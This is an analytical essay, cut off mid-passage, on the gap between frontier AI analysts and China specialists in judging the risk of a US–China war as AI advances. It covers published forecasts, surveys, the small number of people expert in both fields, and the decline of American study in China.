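# The divide in expertise between frontier AI analysts and China specialists

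## The two fields and what they disagree about

Two groups of analysts estimate the risk of war between the United States and China as artificial intelligence advances. Frontier AI analysts study the most capable AI systems, how quickly they are likely to improve and what would follow. China specialists have trained in China's language, politics, economy or military. Many frontier AI analysts expect that AI would be the cause of any war, for instance if one government feared that the other was about to gain an unbeatable lead. Many China specialists expect the causes to be Taiwan and domestic politics. Few people know both subjects well enough to judge which view is more likely to be right.

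### Who they are and what they read

Frontier AI analysts mostly work at AI companies, AI policy institutes and forecasting groups. They read test results for new models, figures on chips and data centres, papers from the labs, and one another's forecasts. They often write about systems that nobody has built yet, so they rely on extending measured trends and writing step-by-step scenarios. In the best-known scenario, AI 2027, the forecasting group AI Futures Project follows an American and a Chinese developer through a race toward superhuman AI. These analysts also like judgements to include numbers, because a number can turn out wrong. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the probabilities that AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) assigned in May and June 2026 to events ranging from a government blocking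 an AI release to the death of a tenth of humanity.

China specialists work at universities, think tanks and government agencies. They read party documents, leaders' speeches and military writing, often in Chinese, and they treat small signs from a secretive political system as evidence. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Surveying the Experts*, polled 79 former US officials and China experts for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. To show the scale of Xi Jinping's military purges, they counted attendance at the Central Committee's October 2025 plenum, where 15 of the committee's 42 military-affiliated members were present. About 57 percent of their respondents thought the purges had hurt the armed forces badly but would not stop China from using significant force in the next two years. Only 13 percent thought the purges would stop China from doing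 so.

The two fields' reading lists overlap. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan cited a translation of China's 2017 national AI plan as well as news about AI spending by Alibaba and American firms. But a person can cite both kinds of source and still have learned how to evaluate only one of them.

### AGI and the ideas built on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most intellectual work, though other definitions are in use. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, lists several, from human-level intelligence to a new form of superintelligent life. Lindsay, who studies technology and war, puts the chance of AGI at roughly zero for 2027, 2030 or 2041, but is referring to a single system that beats people in every area of thought. Someone using a looser definition could accept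 most of Lindsay's argument and still expect AGI soon. The vagueness is also a risk, since a government might decide that a rival has reached AGI, and react, when the rival does not think it has.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The early steps are modest. Lindsay notes that developers at Anthropic already use the company's model, Claude, to help write software for new versions of Claude. If people were no longer involved at all, each generation might build the next one faster, and capabilities could run far ahead of human understanding. This matters for the military balance because it could make a small lead more significant. Suppose, for illustration, that one country is six months ahead and AI then speeds up research fivefold in both. The follower still reaches each capability six months after the leader, but in the meantime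 it faces a rival that is ahead by two and a half years of progress at the old pace. A six-month delay could then decide which side has working defences, even if it hardly mattered before.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay critical of American policy, the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the idea well before ChatGPT, while discussing open and closed AI development. Later writers applied it to rivalry between great powers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a widely read essay that Lindsay quotes, wrote that AGI would provide "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage". In AI 2027, defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent defenceless against cyberattack.

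Alvin Graylin, a technology entrepreneur, raises decent objections in Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He argues that AI development has no finish line, that competitors will copy whatever the leader builds, and that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He adds that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, even as Washington tightened chip export controls. The shrinking gap is good evidence against a long lead but weaker evidence against the recursive argument, because under that argument a lead of two or three months at the right moment might be enough.

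### Where each group expects a war to start

AI could lead to war even if no one wants it. *Great power conflict*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that treats AI as one of the world's most pressing problems, starts from what political scientists call a commitment problem. Two states could strike a fair bargain today, but one of them is gaining power and cannot bind itself to honour the bargain later. AI could make that gain sudden, so a government that believes its rival is close to an economic or military breakthrough has a reason to attack before that happens. According to the Cairo Review essay, the likely forms are a cyberattack or physical attack on data centres, or a Chinese move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the advanced chips that American labs depend on. The essay treats the race for a decisive advantage as a mistake, but it identifies the same danger, because leaders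 who believe in the advantage can act on it whether or not it is real.

A good deal therefore depends on what leaders in Beijing believe. In AI slang, someone is "AGI-pilled" if they are convinced that AGI is near and will matter more than other technologies. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes the American AI policy analyst Dean Ball, who said in December 2025 that China did not seem "that AGI-pilled", and contrasts his remark with a Chinese policy text that explicitly encourages work toward AGI. But encouraging AGI in a policy document falls short of believing it is worth fighting over. If Ball is right, nothing on the Chinese side would trigger the AI route for now, though American fear of China still could.

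China specialists usually begin with Taiwan, which Beijing claims and which Washington arms without promising to defend. They ask what Xi thinks force would achieve, how he judges American resolve, and whether he loses anything by waiting. About 68 percent of the experts Lin and colleagues polled agreed that China saw the United States as less committed to Taiwan than a year before. In *The War in Iran and Cross-Strait Stability* (2026), Yoder nonetheless considers an attack unlikely. Yoder argues that time favours China, which can hope to absorb Taiwan peacefully later, and that a weaker America gives Beijing less reason to attack preventively.

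Yoder and the AI analysts both consider a state deciding whether to act now or wait while the balance of power shifts, but they differ over what is shifting it. If American labs were close to a decisive advantage and Beijing knew it, time would no longer favour China, and Yoder's case for patience would become a case for haste. If no such advantage is coming, or Beijing does not believe in it, AI gives China little reason to act early, and the older questions about Taiwan remain. Neither group can determine alone which scenario is right, because the answer depends on both the technology and what a small number of Chinese leaders think.

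The two fields overlap somewhat, since some AI-side sources also discuss the risk of war over Taiwan. 80,000 Hours calls Taiwan the most obvious issue that could lead the two countries to war. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* objects that most AI forecasts leave out a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI.

### The published estimates

Few frontier AI analysts publish a war-risk estimate, meaning a stated probability of armed conflict between the United States and China over a stated period. 80,000 Hours gives about a one in three chance of a war between any great powers before 2050, which includes the United States against Russia and China against India. Samotsvety (2024), a team of forecasters, gave a 23 percent chance that a war anywhere would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute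 asked its panel about AI directly, and the median expert gave a 1 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 5 percent if it is rapid. The published highlights have no separate figure for a US–China war, though an earlier round of the panel dealt with security and geopolitics.

The usual reference for the US–China pair alone is a crowd forecast, Metaculus' *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (2021). AI analysts consult this crowd, but anyone can forecast on the website, so its users are not a sample of AI analysts.

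The China side has two useful surveys, and neither collected probabilities. One is the poll by Lin and colleagues. The other is Kavanagh's *Will the U.S. go to war over Taiwan?* (2025), written for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours American restraint. Kavanagh wrote to 162 US-based experts on Chinese security, Taiwan and American strategy, and 51 replied. The question's wording in the table comes from the companion page, *Expert survey* (Kavanagh, 2025).

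| Source | Question | Respondents and date | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Some kind of war between great powers before 2050 | One author's judgement, drawing on 2023 forecasts | About 1 in 3 |
| Metaculus | "Will there be a US-China war before 2035?" | 575 forecasters, November 2025 | 15% |
| Kavanagh | Likelihood of a Chinese military invasion of Taiwan in the next five years | 51 experts, early 2025 | About 85% "unlikely" or "very unlikely"; none "very likely" |
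| Lin and colleagues | Risk of a US–China military conflict over Taiwan in the next three years, compared with a year ago | 79 former officials and China experts, 1–18 December 2025 | 41% higher, 24% lower, 35% unchanged |

Subtracting one of these figures from another would be misleading, partly because they concern different events. An invasion of Taiwan might not lead to a war with the United States. Almost 90 percent of Kavanagh's respondents doubted that the United States would stay out entirely, but they split over whether it would send troops or only weapons. A US–China war could also start elsewhere. More of the experts polled by Lin and colleagues named the South China Sea (43 percent) than the Taiwan Strait (33 percent) as the most likely place for Chinese military escalation in 2026.

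The scales differ too. Lin and colleagues' question about Taiwan measures only the direction of change, so an expert who moved from 2 percent to 4 gave the same answer as one who moved from 20 to 40. The word "unlikely" is also imprecise, since American intelligence agencies use it for anything between 20 and 45 percent.

The closest available comparison is hard to interpret because "unlikely" can cover a wide range of probabilities. *Taiwan war timelines* reports that at some point between mid-2025 and mid-2026, traders on Manifold, a prediction market, put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan before 2030 at around 37 percent. Kavanagh's experts considered nearly the same event with nearly the same deadline, and most called it unlikely or very unlikely. We can't tell from Kavanagh's survey whether they meant something like 5 percent, which would be far below the traders' estimate, or 35 percent,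 which would nearly match it.

Crowd forecasts vary just as much with wording. In 2025 Metaculus listed a 49 percent chance of a US–China armed conflict killing at least 100 people before 2050, but only a 15 percent chance on a separate question about a US–China "war" before 2050. The site also gave 15 percent for 2035, which taken literally would mean no added risk between 2035 and 2050. The more likely explanation is that only 60 people had answered the 2050 war question.

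One Metaculus question, *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?*, comes near the real dispute. In 2024, the median among its 36 forecasters was 10 percent, and the 2025 listing had it at 8 percent with 60 forecasters. A much larger crowd on Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* stood at 22 percent in 2026, or about 5 percent for any five years if the risk is spread evenly. Forecasters may therefore think AGI raises the danger somewhat. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because the AGI question had few forecasters and the baseline already includes whatever effect the crowd expects from AI.

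The Open Nuclear Network (2026) used a better design. Working with the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, it asked experts to estimate the chance of a US–China nuclear exchange by 2030, then to estimate it again under different conditions. The baseline estimate was 1.3 percent. It rose to 3.4 percent if the United States deployed nuclear weapons in the region and fell to 1.1 percent if it did not. Asking both AI analysts and China specialists for the chance of war with and without one country nearing AGI would show how much they disagree and about what.

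Chinese estimates are almost entirely missing. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a Conflict over Taiwan Drawing Near?*, a review of forecasts and scenarios, found none from mainland China. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has since used the judgements of dozens of experts to rank ten risks for 2026, but it ranks them by a composite score.

### Silos and plain disagreements

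An expertise silo is a group whose members learn mainly from one another, so relevant knowledge held by another group seldom informs their judgements. Both groups' estimates should change when they share what they know. In a plain disagreement, people already have the same information but weigh it differently, so sharing it leaves their views roughly where they were.

China specialists disagree among themselves on many questions. In December 2025, Lin and colleagues asked a group of them whether US–China relations were more stable than a year before; 26 percent agreed and 57 percent disagreed. The respondents had all followed the same trade war, and most read Chinese and had over twenty years in the field.

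There are signs that the two fields overlap little. Lin and colleagues asked their experts 17 questions, on subjects from rare earths to Russia, and none was about AI. Kavanagh drew names partly from witnesses before a congressional commission on China, but left out those who dealt narrowly with economics or technology. The Council on Foreign Relations' survey for 2026, *Middle East Conflict, Russia-Ukraine War, and U.S.-Venezuela Tensions*, polled more than six hundred foreign policy experts. They did worry about AI, but as the means of a cyberattack on American infrastructure, which the survey listed separately from a crisis between China and Taiwan. On the AI side, *Taiwan war timelines* opens its case by disclaiming expertise on China. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports often hearing such disclaimers in the AI industry.

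These signs are not conclusive. A China specialist may know the AI argument well and leave the question out because they think the argument is too speculative to matter within three years. Accusations of ignorance also need checking. The Cairo Review essay claims that nobody brought together people who understood technology, supply chains and Chinese politics before Washington restricted chip exports to China, but it also credits much of that policy to former staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University centre that studies China and AI together.

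## Who counts as expert in both, and how many there are

An expert in both AI and China knows each field well enough to judge a claim in it from the original sources. Judging a claim that bears on war requires the ability to read Chinese, knowledge of Chinese institutions, an understanding of how developers build frontier models, and a grounding in security policy.

### What each part is for

Suppose a Chinese research institute publishes a plan to reach AGI through self-improving systems, and an analyst abroad has to decide whether the plan makes war more likely. The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, a much more modest aim. Only someone who can read the surrounding text can tell which the writers meant.

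The analyst also has to know who the writers are, because the same paragraph about AGI would mean different things coming from different institutions. 80,000 Hours' careers guide, *China-related AI safety and governance*, lists Chinese bodies of widely varying standing that work on AI policy. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology answers to the industry ministry. The Intellisia Institute is an independent think tank with a weekly AI bulletin. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy consists mostly of retired officials, and 80,000 Hours thinks it has particularly strong influence over policy.

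Technical knowledge helps the analyst decide whether the plan could work. That means knowing roughly how labs train models, how much computing power each stage needs, and when a high test score comes from test questions that leaked into the training data. Someone without this knowledge may mistake a bid for funding for a breakthrough, or the reverse. Knowledge of security policy helps the analyst judge what governments might do in response. It includes how deterrence works and fails, what Washington has promised Taiwan, and whom leaders consult in a crisis.

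These kinds of knowledge go out of date at different speeds. A person who learned to read Chinese in 1995 can probably still read it. Knowledge of who matters in Beijing needs updating after every purge, and an understanding of frontier AI from 2023 is already badly out of date. Someone with expertise in both fields can lose that dual expertise within two or three years by changing jobs.

### How much is enough

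Hardly anyone could do original work in all four areas. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists of science Harry Collins and Robert Evans offer a lower standard. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work with its practitioners well enough to follow their disagreements and raise sensible objections.

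Collins, a sociologist, was a test subject for the idea in 2006. He had spent decades among physicists who hunt for gravitational waves, and he and a working gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions about the field. Nine other researchers in the field compared the answers. Seven couldn't tell which were Collins's, and the other two picked the wrong person. The experiment was tiny, and talking well about known problems is easier than judging a claim that nobody has discussed yet. Still, it suggests that a China specialist doesn't need to have trained a model to understand the people who do, and that an AI analyst doesn't need to have served in an embassy to understand diplomats.

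Collins and Evans rank reading a field's original papers, without talking to its members, below interactional expertise, because a reader can't tell from the papers alone which ones specialists take seriously. For example, a military journal in Beijing may print an article on AI and war that no commander has read, or everyone at the labs may know that a dramatic AI paper failed to replicate months ago. This complicates the definition above, because judging from original sources takes enough contact with a field to know which sources matter. A reasonable standard for dual expertise is interactional expertise in Chinese institutions, frontier AI and security policy, plus the ability to read Chinese well enough to check documents.

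People who fall short of this standard still have opinions about war. *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), by the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, discusses experts who pass judgement in fields where they lack competence, such as Linus Pauling, a Nobel-winning chemist who made strong medical claims for vitamin C. Trespassers often don't notice that they are trespassing, because spotting mistakes in a field takes much the same skill as avoiding them. Ballantyne adds that many important questions are hybrids, which need evidence from several fields. The risk of a US–China war during rapid AI progress is one of these. Frontier AI analysts and China specialists are trespassing when they answer it confidently from their own field alone, even though each may think the question belongs to that field.

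Trespassers can learn the other field, work with someone who knows it, or hold their view less firmly. Ballantyne doesn't want them to keep quiet, because then nobody could answer hybrid questions. The AI writers who disclaim knowledge of China are trying to hold their view less firmly, but a disclaimer only helps if it changes the estimate, for example by widening the range.

### Hard cases

A machine-learning engineer who grew up in Hangzhou, trains models at a Californian lab and has never studied policy does not count as an expert in both fields. The engineer reads Chinese and does frontier work, and both skills take years to acquire. (The US State Department's language school allows about 88 weeks of full-time study for Mandarin.) But growing up in China doesn't teach anyone how the Central Military Commission reaches decisions. A few years in the right policy job might provide that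 knowledge.

A good bilingual reporter who has covered Chinese technology companies for ten years could meet Collins and Evans's standard without ever having built a model or drafted a defence plan. People pick up interactional expertise by talking to practitioners, and reporters do that every day. The weak point is likely to be technical, because a reporter who depends on company engineers to explain a result will struggle to notice when they are all overselling it. Reporting can certainly lead to the other three parts. 80,000 Hours mentions Matthew Pottinger, who worked in Beijing for Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal* from 1998 to 2005 and became US deputy national security adviser in 2019.

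A sinologist who uses chatbots every day knows things about AI that many colleagues don't, such as how well current models handle classical Chinese and what kinds of mistakes they make. But the sinologist doesn't qualify as an expert on AI, because daily use mainly teaches what today's models do, and the arguments about war depend on what models will do in several years and why. An AI analyst who has read dozens of translated policy documents and been on two study tours of Shenzhen doesn't qualify as an expert on China either. Both know more than a complete outsider, and both may wrongly think they know enough.

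It is harder to say whether a team counts as expert in both. In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, an AI analyst and a China specialist write a forecast together, though neither knows the other's subject. The AI analyst puts the chance of a long American lead by 2032 at 20 percent. The China specialist puts the chance that Beijing would attack, if it saw such a lead coming, at 10 percent. They multiply the two and get 2 percent. This calculation assumes that Beijing would see a lead coming if, and only if, there was one. If there is also a 30 percent chance that Chinese leaders come to believe in an American lead that doesn't exist, the risk is 5 percent.

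Neither team member had the job of estimating that 30 percent, which takes some idea of how progress inside an American lab looks from outside and how news of it reaches the Chinese leadership. If the two can question each other's work, they may well find the gap, and it seems fair to credit the team with dual expertise, but they probably won't find it if they only combine work they did separately. Counting individuals will therefore miss some capable teams, while counting institutes that employ both kinds of specialist will include some where the two rarely speak.

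### Counting the people

80,000 Hours guesses that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide work full-time on AI governance (policy and research on how societies should control AI), and that under 10 percent of them work on coordination between China and the West. That makes fewer than 100 people, though the guide later gives the figure more loosely as "around 100". This is the most useful published number, but it measures something narrower than expertise in both fields.

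The 10 percent figure comes from a small sample. In October 2021, three of a combined 60 staff, affiliates and research fellows at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Partnership on AI were working on China-related topics. That is 5 percent, which would halve the total to under 50. 80,000 Hours chose prominent organisations rather than a random sample, and even a random sample with this result would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from 1 to 14 percent, or 10 to 140 people in a field of 1,000.

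The estimate is also old. The guide now covers events from 2025 and lists Chinese institutions as of 2026, but its figure for people dates from 2021. It names eight Chinese think tanks and university centres that do AI-related policy work, and says they have thousands of members. Most of those members presumably work on other things, but the guess of under 1,000 people worldwide probably still left out many researchers in China.

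Coordination is also a different job from analysis. The estimate would include someone who organises meetings between American and Chinese scientists but can't read Chinese or follow a technical paper. It would leave out an analyst in Washington who reads Chinese chip companies' filings to help tighten export controls, because that analyst isn't trying to improve coordination. 80,000 Hours separately describes jobs for China AI analysts at places such as the Carnegie Endowment, Brookings and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, but doesn't estimate how many people hold them.

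Published biographies allow a rough check from the China side. *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026), by the US-China Education Trust (USCET), a Washington non-profit, has a one-paragraph biography of each of the eight members of its working group. The members include a former China director at the National Security Council, a former State Department China coordinator, and professors of Chinese politics and law. None of the eight biographies mentions AI, computing or machine learning. This is weaker evidence than the three in 60, because short biographies leave things out, the group's subject was education, and zero out of eight is compatible with a true share as high as about 30 percent.

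A fair guess is that between a few dozen and a few hundred people outside China are expert in both fields. Growth since 2021 would raise the 80,000 Hours estimate, as would counting the think-tank analysts and reporters it left out. Requiring all four kinds of knowledge would lower it, perhaps by a lot. To get a better count, someone could list the staff of ten AI institutes and ten China programmes, then check their publications for evidence of each kind of knowledge, such as citations of untranslated Chinese documents, technical writing that AI researchers use, and work on military or diplomatic questions. One person could probably do this in a few weeks.

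### The supply of new China specialists

Far fewer Americans now study in China than before the pandemic. The figures below come from Open Doors' *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2025), a fact sheet from the main annual survey of international students.

| Academic year | Americans studying in China | Chinese students in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 11,613 | 363,341 |
| 2018/19 | 11,639 | 369,548 |
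| 2019/20 | 2,481 | 372,532 |
| 2020/21 | 382 | 317,299 |
| 2021/22 | 211 | 290,086 |
| 2022/23 | 469 | 289,526 |
| 2023/24 | 1,749 | 277,398 |

USCET rounds these figures to 11,000 Americans in 2019 and fewer than 2,000 a year now, most of them on short undergraduate programmes. The pandemic accounts for the sudden drop, but numbers were already falling. The PIE News' *US to face "critical shortage" of expertise on China* (2026) gives the peak as nearly 15,000 in 2011/12, so numbers had fallen by more than a fifth by 2019. Recovery has been slow for reasons on both sides, among them suspended federal programmes, students' fear of jeopardising a future security clearance, and Chinese visa refusals for scholars working on sensitive topics.

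The US embassy in Beijing counted fewer Americans studying in China than Open Doors did. According to Camp's *Where Will the Next Generation of China Hands Come From?*, Ambassador Nick Burns asked embassy staff for the number before he left in January 2025. They contacted Chinese universities and arrived at 1,104.

Differences in method probably explain the gap. Open Doors asks American colleges how many of their students earned credit in China at any time in an academic year, so a student who went for six weeks in the summer counts the same as one who stayed all year. The embassy asked Chinese universities how many American students they had, which is closer to a headcount at one moment, and it asked after the 2023/24 academic year had ended. Its count would also include Americans who enrol directly at a Chinese university for a whole degree, whom Open Doors leaves out.

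There may be quite a few American degree students in China. Childs (2026) reports in *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* that 62 percent of Americans who studied abroad in 2024/25 went for the summer or for eight weeks or less. If the same share applied to China a year earlier, only about 660 of the 1,749 stayed longer, and not all of those would have been there at once. The embassy's count of 1,104 must therefore include several hundred people whom Open Doors never counted, unless numbers had jumped by the time the embassy asked. Degree students stay for years, so they are more likely to become specialists than the summer visitors included in the 1,749.

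Some visitors appear in neither count. Open Doors tracks students who study without credit separately. Slides by Martel (2024), covering 2014/15 to 2021/22, show 1,694 such students in China in one year and 58 in another. Since 2023 the Chinese government has also subsidised trips of one to three weeks for American high school and college students. USCET expects these trips to do little to increase the number of specialists, at least in the short and medium term.

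USCET warns of "a critical shortage" of specialists with experience on the ground within a decade, as the present ones retire. It promotes educational exchange, and the US embassy in Beijing paid for the report, so it isn't a neutral judge of whether America needs more exchange. The student numbers come from elsewhere and are reliable, but they are a doubtful guide to the number of future specialists, because most of the 11,000 students who went in 2018/19 were probably never going to study China for a living. Most of the China experts whom Lin and colleagues polled in 2025 had over twenty years in the field, so they started well before the peak in student numbers, when fewer Americans went. A small number of students can still produce good specialists if enough of them stay long enough, which makes it more worrying that so few of those going now are postgraduates.

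Some students have chosen Taiwan instead. It hosted a record number of Americans in 2024/25, according to Childs. Taiwan is a good place to learn to read Chinese, and a future analyst can learn things there about a possible war that they couldn't learn in Beijing. It is less useful for learning how the Communist Party works, and USCET argues that studying China from outside the mainland can't replace first-hand experience there.

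Even a full recovery along the lines USCET proposes would mainly produce expertise in China rather than in AI. Its working group looked only at the social sciences and humanities, and it wants universities to give those subjects more leeway in dealing with China than science and engineering, where it sees higher security risks. The stricter rules may be sensible, but they would still apply to an American who hoped to understand Chinese AI by studying in a Chinese computer science department. Rosie Levine, who runs USCET, told The PIE News that having Americans in China to watch or even take part in innovation is a competitive advantage, but the report's recommendations do less for those Americans than for historians.

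Fewer Americans are learning Chinese in the United States too. The most recent full figures come from the Modern Language Association's census of 2,455 colleges in autumn 2021, *Enrollments in Languages Other Than English*. According to Pinyin News' *US postsecondary enrollments in Chinese trending down*, the census found that enrolment in Chinese fell 14.3 percent between 2016 and 2021, and 105 fewer institutions reported any. Enrolment in Chinese had been falling at two-year colleges since 2009 and at four-year colleges since 2013. Most other languages had larger declines between 2016 and 2021. Seewald (2023) lists drops of 18 percent for Spanish, more than 23 percent for French and 33.6 percent for German. A general loss of interest in languages probably explains more of the decline in Chinese than relations with Beijing do.

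The graduate figures are a better guide to future specialists, and they look worse. Graduate enrolment in Chinese held fairly steady for twenty years, then fell from 1,266 in 2016 to 892 in 2021, the first time since 2002 that it had dropped below 1,000. More encouragingly, the number of institutions teaching Chinese at graduate level rose slightly, from 52 in 2009 to 54 in 2021, and there was one advanced undergraduate enrolment for every three introductory ones, a better ratio than in most languages. The census also took place during the pandemic, so part of the drop may have been temporary. But *Lost in Translation* (2026), from the American college association AAC&U, describes some of the biggest declines yet in language enrolment generally, which makes a strong rebound in Chinese unlikely.

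How much this matters for judging war risk depends on when AGI arrives. A student who stayed away from Beijing in 2021 would have become an experienced analyst in the mid-2030s. Losing such students is a good reason to worry if AGI arrives in 2045, but if it arrives by 2030, the people who already have the training matter most.

### Whether Chinese-born researchers fill the gap

In 2023/24 the United States had about 159 Chinese students for every American student in China. Childs puts the number of Chinese students in the United States at 254,458 for 2025/26, including 114,043 at graduate level. Nearly all of them can read Chinese, and a large share study technical subjects. If 57 percent study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, the rate for international students in general, that is about 145,000 people. If one in a thousand of those, about 145 people, went on to work on China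 and AI policy, they would outnumber the whole field of China–Western AI coordination, based on 80,000 Hours' 2021 estimate.

Chinese-born researchers could easily make up for the missing American students in language and technical skill. But most of them, like the engineer from Hangzhou, don't know much about elite politics or military planning, which a computer science degree doesn't teach. Some jobs that would teach them security policy are also closed to non-citizens because they require an American security clearance. But 80,000 Hours expects only a small fraction of posts at the main think tanks to need one.

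This group looks like the best near-term source of more people with dual expertise. Teaching policy to someone who already reads Chinese and understands frontier models should take less time than teaching Chinese to an AI analyst, and perhaps less than teaching machine learning to a China specialist, though that comparison is closer. But the pool is shrinking. The number of Chinese students in the United States has fallen by nearly a third since 2019/20.

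## Mistakes each field makes without the other

Some people in AI have misunderstood why Beijing wants Taiwan, and some AI forecasts leave out any war that AI doesn't cause. At least one well-informed writer on China has played down Chinese companies' interest in AGI, and foreign-policy writing has sometimes treated talk of rapid AI progress as hype. A few of these claims were wrong when made, but others were judgements that could still turn out right, and counting those as mistakes would make both fields look more ignorant than they are.

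### Why Beijing wants Taiwan

Dan Wang, a Stanford-based writer on Chinese technology, says in the annual essay *2025 letter* that people everywhere ask when Beijing intends to seize Taiwan, but only people in San Francisco insist that it wants the island for its AI chips. Wang replies that Beijing has historical and geopolitical reasons for wanting Taiwan, that nobody can take a chip factory by force, and that Beijing had wanted the island for about seventy years before anyone was discussing AI.

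The San Francisco version is wrong because Beijing had already claimed Taiwan for nearly four decades when TSMC opened in 1987. AI analysts are better placed to explain the point about factories, which takes some technical knowledge. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, much of TSMC's advantage reportedly lies in its engineers and in knowledge that few people have. An invader could therefore capture the buildings and still be unable to make the chips.

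Beijing's recent diplomacy is also better explained by its claim to sovereignty over Taiwan than by a desire for chips. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 11 Taiwan* (2025), a report to Congress, found that 119 countries had signed statements endorsing Beijing's "One China principle" by January 2025, up from 51 in February 2023. Such statements help Beijing win acceptance of its claim to Taiwan but do little to help it obtain chips. The commission also counted 3,075 Chinese military flights into Taiwan's air defence zone in 2024, up from 20 in 2019. Because that increase overlaps with the AI boom, someone who knew nothing else about Taiwan might take it as evidence that Beijing wants the island for its chips.

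Getting Beijing's motive wrong leads to wrong predictions. If Beijing wanted chips, the danger should fall as TSMC builds factories in Arizona and China's own chipmakers improve. If it wants Taiwan itself, neither development removes the danger, and analysts should pay more attention to politics on both sides of the strait. Taylor (2026), a former Pentagon country director for Taiwan and China, worries that Beijing misreads Taiwanese opinion because it talks only to the opposition Kuomintang and avoids the governing Democratic Progressive Party. That kind of misreading could start a war even in a year when little happened in AI.

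Wang's story is only an anecdote, though, and Wang doesn't say who the people were or how many there were. They may not include anyone who publishes on AI and war. Some people close to the field know better. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI write, the discussion of *An invasion of Taiwan is uncomfortably likely* covers military build-ups and whether younger Chinese leaders might let old grievances go.

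China can't expect to capture a working chip factory in Taiwan, but it could stop that factory from supplying America. An article in Lawfare, a national-security publication, argues that if Beijing feared an insurmountable American advantage in AI, the chance to cut off America's chips would give it a second reason to move against Taiwan, though politics would remain the main one. The United States now has more to lose from a cutoff. According to Brookings (2026), American dependence on Taiwanese chips has grown with AI, and in December 2025 Taiwan exported more to the United States than China did. It is a mistake to say that Beijing wants Taiwan for its chips, but we don't know whether chips could affect the timing of an attack.

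### Wars that have nothing to do with AI

AI forecasters who understand Beijing's motives still have to account for an ordinary Taiwan war. *Taiwan war timelines*, a post apparently written in the first half of 2026, criticizes most AI forecasters for leaving this out. It points out that the AI Futures Project's overall forecasts don't mention a possible conflict, and that in another AI scenario China doesn't blockade Taiwan until 2034, and then only in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI development.

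To gauge what the forecasts omit, the author looked at Manifold, where traders gave a 37 percent chance of an invasion before 2030 and around 22 percent for one by the end of 2027. The author, who admits to being "no China expert", thought 22 percent was a bit high and had bet accordingly.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, replied to the post but didn't address the complaint about Taiwan. The post had originally said that the people behind AI 2027 now expected AI to take off in the 2030s. Kokotajlo called this misleading and linked to a graph of their changing forecasts, and the author narrowed the sentence to "some of the forecasters".

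Another commenter thought the correction made little difference. On that commenter's reading, the forecasters gave at most a 27 percent chance of an automated coder, an AI that can take over a lab's programming, by January 2028. If that is right, and an invasion and an automated coder are independent, Manifold's 22 percent chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 implies at least a 16 percent chance that China invades by then and before any automated coder exists. An AI forecast that counts only wars over AI leaves out this risk.

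The true figure may be much lower. Most of Kavanagh's experts called an invasion within five years unlikely or very unlikely. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs's 2024 review found that forecasters rated the overall risk of war as low, even though many experts expected China to use some kind of force within a decade. Even if China invaded, the United States might not get involved. But even half of Manifold's figure is 8 percent, which is a lot to leave out without saying so. The post's author doesn't object to models that ignore outside shocks, as long as forecasters say so and estimate how likely those shocks are. That seems right, and it makes the omission easy to repair.

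A Taiwan war would also upset forecasts of AI progress, so anyone who gives a date for AGI is making an assumption about Taiwan, whether or not they mention it. The post cites an estimate that TSMC's competitors would need 20 months to catch up with it, and a much gloomier prediction that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. A commenter notes that the gloomier prediction dates from 2022, before TSMC's factory in Arizona started production. The author isn't sure which country would lose more, because China gets much of its computing power from Taiwan too.

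### Chinese companies and AGI

Wang is right about Taiwan's history but overgeneralizes about Chinese ambitions in AI. The same letter says Chinese companies care more about putting AI into robots and production lines than about building superintelligence. Dean Ball, who works on AI policy rather than on China, said much the same that month.

The claim may well be true as a comparison between the American and Chinese industries, but DeepSeek, the Hangzhou lab that surprised Silicon Valley in January 2025, was already an exception. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese technology site 36Kr in July 2024, "Our destination is AGI." He thought it might take two, five or even ten years, but that people alive now would see it. The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025) repeated those remarks in English nine months before Wang's letter, so a reader didn't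 need Chinese to find them.

A much fuller account leaked in July 2026. According to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) in the *South China Morning Post*, it was a transcript of a closed meeting in May between Liang and potential investors, and DeepSeek did not confirm that it was authentic.

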